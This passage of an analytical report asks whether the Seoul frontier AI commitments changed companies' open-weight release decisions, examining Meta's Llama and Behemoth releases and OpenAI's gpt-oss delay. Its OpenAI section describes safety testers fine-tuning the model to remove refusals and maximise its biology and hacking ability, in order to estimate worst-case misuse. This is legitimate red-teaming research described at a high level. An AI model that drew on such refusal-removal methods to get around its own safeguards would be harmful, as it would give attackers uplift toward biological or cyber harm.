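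Seven of the nine companies in the index had signed the Seoul commitments, but only three of those, Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, usually release weights. The index omits most of the companies whose releases matter here, including G42, Nvidia and the Technology Innovation Institute. It lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", but that description comes from Anthropic's own survey response. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it.

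Both organisations also criticise clauses that let companies depart from their own thresholds. SaferAI found that Meta's critical threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and that a 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's framework let the company justify a deployment on the grounds that it added little risk compared with competitors' models. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. These clauses matter especially for open weights, because one company's release permanently lowers the marginal risk that others can claim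 for theirs.

### Whether the trackers cover release decisions

METR's report and SaferAI's study cover only what companies have written in their frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also drew on research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. SaferAI then narrowed its scope because companies publish such different amounts that the larger ones might have had an advantage. The Midas Project mainly checked whether companies had produced the policies they had promised.

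Some of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators come closer. They cover whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities before a release, how hard its testers try to bring those capabilities out, and whether outside experts can examine the model first. None of the 37 covers whether a test result crossed the company's threshold or what the company then did about the release.

A footnote to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* contains the clearest comparison of a model with a threshold. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, though it had promised in its framework to share them. The draft was not yet company policy, so xAI did not strictly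 break its own rule. But the thresholds did not stop the release, and a reader who saw only the August framework would not know that Grok 4 had exceeded the ones in the draft.

The Future of Life Institute describes some restricted releases in the introduction to its index, but these involved hosted models. It notes that Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, and that companies had judged some new models too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended.

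The trackers' headline results can omit even well-known decisions about weights, whatever their cause. OpenAI publicly delayed its open-weight model in 2025, and Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026. Both decisions came before the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June 2026, but neither is among the index's key findings.

### How much an empty record proves

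A tracker based on published documents misses any release that a company cancelled without announcing it. It also usually can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices private, a limitation that the Future of Life Institute acknowledges.

The lack of a recorded case is only weak evidence that signing changed no weight release, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that signing changed at least one release, and a 10% chance that a given tracker would report such a case. Finding nothing in that tracker would lower the 20% to about 18%. Finding nothing in four such trackers would lower it to about 14%, if each tracker's chance of reporting the case were independent of the others.

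But the trackers aren't independent. They rely on many of the same documents, and the Future of Life Institute bases its assessment of frameworks on SaferAI's criteria and evidence. If one tracker misses a cancelled release because nobody announced it, the others probably will too. The right figure is therefore closer to 18% than to 14%. The 10% may also be too high, because decisions as public as OpenAI's and Meta's are missing from the index's key findings.

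### Where a threshold could have stopped a release

The trackers are much better at showing that a threshold did not stop a company from releasing model weights than at showing that one did. They have established fairly reliably which signatories lack a published threshold, and a company with no threshold cannot have been stopped by one.

Sixteen signatories release weights at least sometimes. Five of them, 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, have no published framework. These five are half of the ten signatories that usually release weights, so many of the companies where a framework, the pledge's main mechanism, would matter most don't have one. Cohere, which also releases weights, has a framework, but METR found no capability thresholds or halting conditions in it. Google and OpenAI had frameworks before they signed, so signing is less likely to explain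 what they did.

That leaves eight companies. METR found both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment at five of them: Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Four of these published their frameworks in the month of the deadline, and xAI published a draft that month. Naver and Nvidia are weaker candidates because their frameworks have halting conditions but no capability thresholds. IBM's status is uncertain because METR left its document out of the comparison.

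This argument doesn't rule out that a company set a threshold privately, or that its executives held back a model simply because they had promised not to deploy dangerous ones. Neither is very likely at the five companies with no published framework. Publishing one was the easiest part of the pledge to carry out and the easiest for outsiders to check, so a company that didn't do it seems unlikely to have quietly given up a release to honour the rest.

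## Meta's Llama releases before and after its framework

Among the companies whose frameworks contain both capability thresholds and halting conditions, Meta offers the best before-and-after comparison because it released its most capable open models both before and after it had thresholds. Meta signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B that July, and published its framework on 3 February 2025. On 5 April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it never released.

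Llama 3.1 came out two months after Meta signed the Seoul commitments, so comparing it with Llama 4 tests the effect of Meta's framework, not of signing. The best evidence of Meta's attitude before signing is an interview that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 18 April 2024. Zuckerberg said that Meta had not committed to releasing everything it built, and that it wouldn't open-source a model if the model's abilities changed in kind and releasing it seemed irresponsible. When Patel asked what sort of change he meant, Zuckerberg replied that it was hard to answer in the abstract. Meta was therefore willing in principle to withhold weights before Seoul, but had no stated threshold for doing so.

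### Llama 3.1 405B

Fortune (2024) reported that Llama had mostly caught up with its closed rivals in speed and accuracy by July 2024. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, was therefore close enough to the frontier for the Seoul commitments to cover it even on a strict reading. Meta had not yet set any thresholds, which were not due until February 2025, but it had already run the kind of tests needed to apply one.

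*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes a study of whether the model helped people plan chemical and biological attacks. Teams of two, with either no formal scientific training or a moderate amount, had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. The control teams could use only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3, equipped with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant papers. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail, ability to avoid detection and likelihood of success. The teams with Llama 3 did not do significantly better, and Meta concluded that releasing the model carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

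To test whether Llama helps people carry out cyberattacks, 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experts, attempted one hacking challenge using the internet and then another of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama. Neither the experts nor the novices improved significantly. Everyone had practised by the time they used Llama, which should have made an improvement more likely unless the second challenge was harder. Meta also had the 405B model attack a server with known vulnerabilities on its own, and it failed to break in on all 23 runs. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) notes that Meta published the code for this last test, so outsiders could check it.

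The tests had weaknesses. Meta published its conclusion about chemical and biological weapons without the underlying scores, and its description of the study doesn't mention testing a version of Llama with its refusals removed. But Meta compared the model with what people could already do and decided to release it on that basis, seven months before it had a framework. The Seoul commitments may have encouraged the testing, but so may the 2023 White House commitments, which Meta (2023) cited in its submission to the first AI safety summit.

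### The February 2025 framework

In the opening lines of its framework, Meta (2025) describes the scope as "in line with" the Seoul commitments it signed in May 2024, and a newsroom post by Meta (2025) uses the same phrase about the framework's role in release decisions. The wording doesn't settle whether Meta would have written a framework without the commitments. But Meta published its framework a week before the deadline, and Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a commentary from a US advocacy group, observed that Meta had not acted entirely at its own discretion. Seoul is the most likely reason that Meta had published thresholds by the time it released Llama 4.

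The framework covers six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cyberattacks and three involving chemical or biological weapons. They include an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and the spread of known weapons to people with low or moderate skill. For each outcome, Meta describes one or more "threat scenarios", which are steps essential to causing it, such as a small group learning to reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta then assigns each model to one of three levels.

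| Level | What the model could do | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant help with a threat scenario | Releases it |
| High | Gives significant help, but doesn't make any scenario possible | Does not release it, limits access to a core research team and tries to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of release | Stops development and limits access to a few experts |

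A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Suppose a new Llama model could guide an amateur through producing a pathogen, but a competitor's model could too. The amateur would not need Llama, so Llama would not be critical. The Center for AI Policy complained that "uniquely" was unclear in this situation, but Meta's definition, in an appendix, seems to favour the more permissive reading. In its 2026 framework, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to".

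The high level matters more for weight releases, because reaching it is enough to prevent a model's release. The test is whether the model provides "significant uplift", where uplift is how much it improves someone's performance compared with the resources they already have, including existing AI models. So if a competitor has already published an equally dangerous model, a new Llama model may provide little uplift and count as moderate. Meta doesn't say how much uplift is significant. It argues that the science of testing is too immature for a fixed number, and leaves the final assessment to senior managers.

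The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model must have every capability a scenario requires before it crosses a threshold, so a model that helped with only one important step would not cross it. This is a reasonable criticism of the critical level and of Meta's first round of tests, which check for all the capabilities together. It is less convincing for the high level, which a model can reach by greatly improving performance on key tasks without making the whole scenario possible.

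If a model enables a scenario but other barriers to the catastrophe remain, Meta can also add those barriers to the framework as new scenarios and move the model from critical to high risk. That could let development resume, but it would not by itself allow Meta to publish the weights.

On paper, the framework could stop a weight release. Meta promises to assess the risk of each model in the form it plans to release, and some of the mitigations it lists, such as misuse filters and blocking users by location, don't work on downloaded copies. So the same model could be high-risk as an open release but moderate-risk inside Meta's own apps.

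Meta's test for the high level closely resembles its 2024 weapons study, which also measured how much Llama helped people of low or moderate skill. Since that study found no significant uplift, Llama 3.1 would probably have counted as moderate, at least for those weapons. Meta seems largely to have turned its existing practice into a rule. It also added a public promise not to release a model if the result was bad.

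### Llama 4 Scout and Maverick

Scout and Maverick were the first major Llama models that Meta released under the framework. Maverick was considerably more capable than Llama 3.1 405B. According to Meta's figures, reproduced on Microsoft's model catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Maverick scored 69.8% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 49.0% for the older model, and 43.4% on a coding test, compared with 27.7%. Meta's framework lists graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry among the capabilities that could enable a weapons scenario, so Meta could not assume that the reassuring result from 2024 still applied.

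Yet Meta disclosed much less about its tests. In the Llama 4 model card, it reports using "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to test whether the models would help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack, but gives no result. For cyberattacks, it gives a conclusion but no figures. The *Meta Transparency Report*, an assessment by Stanford University's research centre CRFM, quotes Meta's finding that the models do not "introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes".

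Meta's model card for Llama 4 doesn't assign the model a level under the framework. Even the card's conclusion about cyberattacks is more relevant to the critical level, which concerns whether a model makes a catastrophe possible, than to the high level, which determines whether Meta may publish the weights. A model could give an attacker significant help while falling well short of enabling a catastrophe.

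The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the documents that seven developers published with their leading models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported how their model measured against their own framework, but Meta did not. Meta's card had one page on severe risks, while Google DeepMind published eight, OpenAI 16 and Anthropic 36. Stanford CRFM likewise gave Meta credit for disclosing its thresholds but not for disclosing the results of its risk assessment.

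Meta may have classified Llama 4 as moderate risk without saying so, since that is the only level at which it permits a release. Or it may have decided that the framework didn't apply. The framework covers only frontier models, as the Seoul commitments do, but the definition in its appendix is narrower and mentions only models that exceed the most advanced ones. Zuckerberg told Patel in a second interview, *Mark Zuckerberg*, that Behemoth would be Meta's "first model that's sort of at the frontier", which implies that Scout and Maverick weren't. Patel pointed out that Maverick ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

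The first explanation seems more likely, at least for cyber risks. In the card, Meta describes threat modelling and tests for "catastrophic threat scenario outcomes", which closely matches the language of its framework. Its staff had probably begun to use the framework, even if they didn't publish a classification.

Meta did restrict the release in one way, by withholding the Llama 4 licence's usual rights from people living in the European Union and companies based there. European regulation is a much more plausible reason for this than the framework, because nothing in the framework singles out Europe and a licence term would hardly deter someone planning an attack.

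### Behemoth

Meta released the weights of Scout and Maverick, but Behemoth looks at first like a model it withheld. In its launch statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta called Behemoth "our most powerful model yet" and reported that it beat leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on several science and mathematics tests. The model had more than two trillion parameters and was still in training. Meta had a framework by then, and Zuckerberg regarded the model as close to the frontier.

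Meta never published Behemoth's weights. In July 2025, Zuckerberg gave safety as a reason for being more selective about open releases (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). From these facts alone, one could reasonably suspect that Behemoth had crossed a threshold.

Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025) instead attributes the delay to engineers' struggles to improve the model significantly. It reports that Meta's internal target slipped from April to June and then to the autumn or later. Some staff reportedly doubted that the model was enough of an improvement on earlier versions to release, and others worried that it would not live up to Meta's public claims.

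Two months later the *New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed it because of disappointing internal results. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, which summarises that report, adds that testing stopped after Meta launched a new Superintelligence Lab, whose leaders discussed developing a closed model instead. A Meta spokesperson said the company would keep releasing leading open models but had never released everything it developed.

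None of these accounts mentions a dangerous test result. When Zuckerberg discussed his concerns about Behemoth with Patel, he said it was so large that Meta had to build new infrastructure to finish training it, and that ordinary developers might struggle to use it. His July warning was about the risks of superintelligence in general. It came about two weeks after the reports that his new lab was considering a closed model, so he could have been preparing the public for a commercial change. By December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) was describing plans for a model that Meta might keep closed and sell access to. That commercial motive matters more for Meta's Muse models of 2026.

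The press accounts rely on anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment on the delay. Still, Meta apparently never attributed the decision to its new framework. This is modest evidence against a safety reason, because saying the model was too dangerous to release would have been more flattering than saying it wasn't good enough.

If poor performance alone was enough to stop Behemoth's release, signing the Seoul commitments did not change the decision. Counting every announced but unreleased model as a case of restraint would wrongly include Behemoth. Still, a disappointing model can be dangerous, and Behemoth might have failed a biology test that nobody outside Meta knows about.

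### Models below the threshold

Meta published its best available weights before it had thresholds and again two months after adopting them. This may be only weak evidence that the framework had no effect, because if Scout and Maverick gave no significant help with any threat scenario, Meta would have released them under a strict framework, a lax one or none.

This objection greatly weakens the comparison. Suppose an observer thinks Meta's framework is equally likely to be a real constraint or an empty one. If Meta would release a model like Maverick 95% of the time with a real constraint and 99% of the time without one, seeing the release lowers the observer's probability that the constraint is real only from 50% to about 49%.

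The objection assumes that Llama 4 was below the framework's threshold for high risk, but Meta has published too little to show this. For chemical and biological weapons, outsiders know that Meta decided to release the models but have no test result to compare with the threshold. If the models were above it, their release would be strong evidence that the framework did not constrain Meta.

The Llama releases are stronger evidence against the idea that signing made Meta generally more cautious. In the eleven months after it signed, Meta released the weights of its largest Llama 3 model and then two Llama 4 models, and there is no sign that it withheld or delayed any of them for safety reasons. Meta had also promised at Seoul to be transparent about how it carried out the commitments, but it published far less evidence of its testing for Llama 4 than for Llama 3.1, though it may have tested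 Llama 4 as thoroughly.

A better test of the framework would be a model that came close to the high risk level and was good enough for Meta to want to release it. Behemoth may have come close to that level, but by most accounts it didn't perform well enough for Meta to want to release it.

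## OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model in 2025

In July 2025, only days before the planned launch, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since 2019. It gave safety as the reason, which Meta never did for holding back Behemoth. OpenAI released the model about three weeks later with detailed test results, so outsiders can check its explanation. It seems to have used the time for safety testing, but it would very probably have done so even if it had not signed the Seoul commitments.

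### From the announcement to the release

After releasing GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI kept its leading language models closed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, was considering an exception long before Seoul. In an October 2022 email to the board, disclosed in a lawsuit and quoted by Willison (2026), he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own hardware. He wanted to do so "before Stability or someone else does" because he thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money.

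Nothing came of that plan. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful open-weight reasoning model. When a Reddit user asked Altman soon afterwards about releasing weights, he replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

On 31 March 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model within months (Reuters, *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*, 2025). Fortune (2025) called this an apparent about-face. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave a commercial reason for the release. He said startups and developers wanted models they could adapt and run on their own premises (also quoted in Willison, 2025). *OpenAI Announces Open-Weight Model with Reasoning*, a short summary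 by Borgmann on a personal website, says OpenAI also planned from the start to test the model under its Preparedness Framework, with help from outside experts.

Altman then postponed the release twice. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes both announcements. On 11 June he wrote that the model would come later in the summer because the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing", which he never explained. On 12 July he wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week, but "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He gave no new date and said OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were released. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, said the bar was high because "this one can't be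 deprecated".

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August. Only the July delay could have been due to a safety commitment, because Altman attributed the June delay to research.

### What OpenAI tested

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI may deploy a High model only with adequate safeguards, and most safeguards stop working once people can download the weights, so a High rating would have come close to ruling out a weight release.

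OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b in the form it planned to release, and the model did not reach High in any category. That test did not cover what an attacker could do by retraining the model, so OpenAI then retrained it as an attacker might, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch.

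OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with access to a web browser, and the other in hacking. It did not do this for self-improvement because it thought the model was far from the High threshold in that area and that a little extra training would not change that.

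The table shows how the worst-case versions performed, based on the paper and the model card. A "strong expert" is one at the 80th percentile of the experts tested.

| Test | Human comparison | Worst-case gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% for experts | Above |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% on average | Above |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for experts' most common answers | Between the two |
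| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |
| Attacking simulated computer networks | None measured | Solved none unaided |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the results and concluded that even the worst-case versions did not reach High. In biology, this conclusion depends heavily on the two tests of finding errors in laboratory procedures, because the model matched or beat a reasonable human standard on the others. The conclusion is still plausible, because someone who can't work out why an experiment failed is unlikely to complete a difficult one. But OpenAI had no fixed pass mark. Wallace and colleagues describe the final decision as "a holistic process" in which OpenAI also considers threat models and available safeguards.

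The paper also compares the worst-case versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the worst-case version beat o3 by one percentage point on hands-on laboratory knowledge and scored lower on everything else. The version trained for hacking scored three points lower than o3 on the hardest set of hacking challenges. Extra training helped little with hacking, apparently because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon.

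Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. They used fairly little training data, gave the model simple tools, and mostly tested it on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Still, OpenAI published far more than Meta had for Llama 4. It named the threshold, tested the model as an attacker might modify it, and reported where it fell short.

### How much risk the release added

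OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss-120b would give people access to more dangerous biological capabilities than existing open-weight models did. At first it compared the model mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. Partway through the process, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI added both to the comparison. Neither company has signed the Seoul commitments.

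On most of the biology tests, at least one of these three models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. On the unpublished laboratory procedures, however, both the released and the worst-case versions of gpt-oss-120b scored significantly higher than all three. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was openly available. The comparison probably overstates the added risk, because OpenAI gave its own model extra training and a browser but tested the other three largely unmodified.

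The delay made this comparison more favourable to OpenAI. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in the same week that Altman announced the delay, and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking in late July. If OpenAI had launched on schedule, its model would have been compared mainly with R1-0528. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, found that the worst-case gpt-oss-120b scored about three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a browser. By August, OpenAI could say that newer models had roughly caught up.

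Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, since a series of releases that each add a little risk could together add a lot. OpenAI's High threshold is a measure of absolute risk, at least in principle, because a model can reach it even if others have already released a similar one.

### What the outside reviewers did

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist, to review its method for building the worst-case versions. They received an early draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the people who wrote it. SecureBio also ran its own biology tests, and the worst-case versions scored about the same as o3 on average.

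The reviewers made 22 recommendations. According to the model card, OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, updated its virology test, and created the test based on unpublished procedures. That test drew on 52 procedures from scientists' own laboratory work, and OpenAI had 12 experts with doctorates answer the questions for comparison. Unpublished procedures were worth testing because a model may have seen the answers to published material in training.

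OpenAI rejected a reviewer's recommendation to drop the published-procedures test, one of the tests on which its biology conclusion depended. The reviewer said the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI argued that removing it would leave a major gap. Dropping it would probably not have changed the outcome, since the model also fell short on the new test. The reviewers advised on the method and did not decide whether OpenAI should release the model.

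### Whether the delay changed the model

OpenAI did modify gpt-oss for safety. It filtered hazardous material, especially about biological weapons, out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It later trained the models to refuse harmful requests.

The reduction in biology data seems to have had little effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology. Removing half of a subject's data may leave enough to learn it from. The comparison did not isolate the effect of the filter that gpt-oss reused from GPT-4o, so it does not show that removing the most hazardous documents is useless.

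None of these modifications appears to have resulted from the July delay. SecureBio finished testing the worst-case version before Kimi K2 came out, so no later than the week of the delay. Wallace and colleagues ran their tests on a nearly finished model with capabilities similar to those of the released one. OpenAI had therefore filtered the data, done almost all of the training and built at least one worst-case version by the time Altman postponed the launch.

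The delay did add testing. OpenAI tested Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the delay. OpenAI may also have used the time to carry out some of the reviewers' recommendations, although the model card doesn't date them. It could also have made small, unreported adjustments to the model's refusals. On the available evidence, though, the delay changed when OpenAI released the weights and how much it knew about them, but not the weights themselves.

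### Why OpenAI postponed the launch

OpenAI's launch of another product during the delay supports Altman's explanation. On 17 July, five days after he announced the delay, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a hosted product that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, meaning that it may help novices make biological weapons. Wallace and colleagues write that this made it especially important to test the biological capabilities of gpt-oss. OpenAI must have been preparing that classification when it postponed the open-weight model, so it had a good reason to check that model before publishing its weights.

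Competition is an obvious alternative explanation for the delay. Altman had promised an open model better than any then available, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Confirms Planning Open Source AI Model*, so the arrival of Kimi K2 could have been embarrassing. Phillips's *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* presented the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep up with Chinese open models. When OpenAI released its model, it declined to publish general performance comparisons with the Chinese models, according to Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025).

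However, the nearly finished version that OpenAI was testing before Kimi K2 appeared was already about as capable as the one it released. If OpenAI had delayed to overtake Kimi K2, the model should have improved noticeably between July and August. OpenAI might have tried to improve it and failed, but there is no evidence of this. Competition also gave the company a reason to hurry, because each week's delay gave developers more time to build on Chinese models instead.

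The GPT-5 launch is harder to dismiss as a reason for the delay. OpenAI launched its new flagship on 7 August, two days after gpt-oss, so by waiting it avoided offering a strong free model for several weeks before its paid products improved. But OpenAI had been ready to launch gpt-oss in mid-July, more than three weeks before GPT-5, and had already limited the commercial risk in other ways. Goldman cites Dylan Patel, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, who thought OpenAI had deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known components to avoid giving away its best techniques. The GPT-5 schedule may have reduced the commercial harm of the delay without being the reason for it.

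OpenAI's concern for safety is difficult to separate from its concern for reputation. Gpt-oss was its first open-weight language model in six years, and a harmful one could have done the company lasting damage. A company that cared only about its reputation might have run the same tests. Law is a weaker explanation for the delay, because models already on the market when the EU's duties began on 2 August had two more years to comply, which gave OpenAI a reason not to delay.

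Altman's statement alone would be weak evidence of a safety motive, as would any company's account of itself. But the published tests, the competitors added during the delay and the classification of ChatGPT agent also support that motive, so OpenAI most likely delayed the model mainly because it wanted more safety testing.

### Whether Seoul had anything to do with it

It is much less likely that the Seoul commitments caused that testing. Neither Altman's announcement of the delay nor the model card mentions them, and no other OpenAI statement on the delay or the release appears to cite them. In the card, OpenAI cites its Preparedness Framework to explain the tests, and Wallace and colleagues take their threshold from the same document.

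The framework predates the summit, but OpenAI revised it in April 2025 and used the revised definition of High for gpt-oss. Signing the Seoul commitments could therefore have mattered if it had led OpenAI to make the rule stricter. But the 2023 version already barred the company from deploying a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and the revision allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

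The idea of testing a retrained model also predates the commitments. In the model card, OpenAI calls this view "longstanding" and quotes its own submission to a US government consultation in the spring of 2024, before the summit. The submission said that developers should test for the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify an open-weight model, including by fine-tuning. The filter for hazardous training data is older than the commitments too, since OpenAI had used it for GPT-4o, which came out eight days before the summit opened. OpenAI's 2023 promise to the White House also covered biological and cyber testing.

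gpt-oss is a good example of compliance with the Seoul commitments, because OpenAI tested for the most foreseeable misuse of an open-weight model. But OpenAI had been recommending such tests before it signed, so we can't infer much about the effect of signing from its compliance in 2025.

Signing the Seoul commitments probably had little effect on the delay. For a rough estimate, suppose there is a 70% chance that OpenAI postponed the launch mainly for safety testing, and a 5% chance that it would not have done that testing if it had never signed. The chance that signing caused the delay is then 3.5%. The 5% allows for the possibility that a public promise made it harder for OpenAI to abandon its framework or apply it carelessly under commercial pressure. Someone who thinks this is more likely might choose 15%, which would raise the result to only about 11%.

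The framework itself is more likely to have influenced OpenAI's decision. Without a threshold for High, OpenAI would have had less reason to build worst-case versions of its model or to spend weeks checking them. But the worst-case versions tested below the threshold, so gpt-oss doesn't show what OpenAI would have done with a High result. Wallace and colleagues say only that their findings "contributed to our decision" to release the model.

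### OpenAI's later open-weight models

OpenAI has released other open-weight models since August 2025, but only for specialised tasks. On 29 October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, in the same two sizes as gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the models as versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to sort messages according to a safety policy written by the developer using them. They added little new risk, because anyone could already download and fine-tune gpt-oss.

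In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal information in text. The company said it wanted to give developers practical tools for protecting privacy and security. The Decoder explains that the model labels parts of a text rather than generating text, so it could hardly give someone instructions for an attack.

OpenAI has not released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. The newest entries on its list of releases, which run to November 2026, don't include one. Users have asked for a newer version on the company's forum, in the thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. OpenAI was still using gpt-oss-120b as a benchmark in August 2026, when it published the first results for its own AI chip in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

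OpenAI has not said that it withheld a successor. In July 2026, it joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Five days later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) listed OpenAI among dozens of companies that had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict the technology. These positions are compatible, but neither shows whether OpenAI plans to release another strong open-weight model.

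The Preparedness Framework did affect OpenAI's closed models that year. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI held back an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026).

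Publishing the weights of a model like Astra would be very hard to reconcile with the framework. This doesn't explain why OpenAI hasn't released a smaller, weaker model, which might still fall below High. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, so the framework may now rule out more of them. OpenAI may also have decided that another free model would compete with its paid ones, or that it had better uses for its researchers' time.

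## Signatories that released weights with no reported change

Meta left one model unreleased and OpenAI delayed a launch, but most other signatories that publish weights have kept publishing them. None of the others is known to have withheld or modified a model because of its Seoul commitments.

Among these companies, Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute released weights with no framework, and xAI released them with one that was three days old. Amazon, Google and Nvidia released theirs under published frameworks. The first six companies' releases can show whether signing was enough to make a company more cautious. The Amazon, Google and Nvidia releases can show whether a framework's threshold had that effect, but only if the model had some chance of crossing it.

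### Releases without an established framework

| Company | Release | Date | Parameters in the largest version | Framework at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 2 | August 2025 | About 270 billion | Final version, three days old |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | None |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | None |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-9B | June 2024 | 9 billion | None |
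| Zhipu | GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion | None |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion | None, and not yet a signatory |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 456 billion | None |
| 01.AI | Yi-Coder | September 2024 | 9 billion | None, and not yet a signatory |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon 3 | December 2024 | 10 billion | None |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | 34 billion | None |

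IBM is in a similar position. According to METR, it has summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks.

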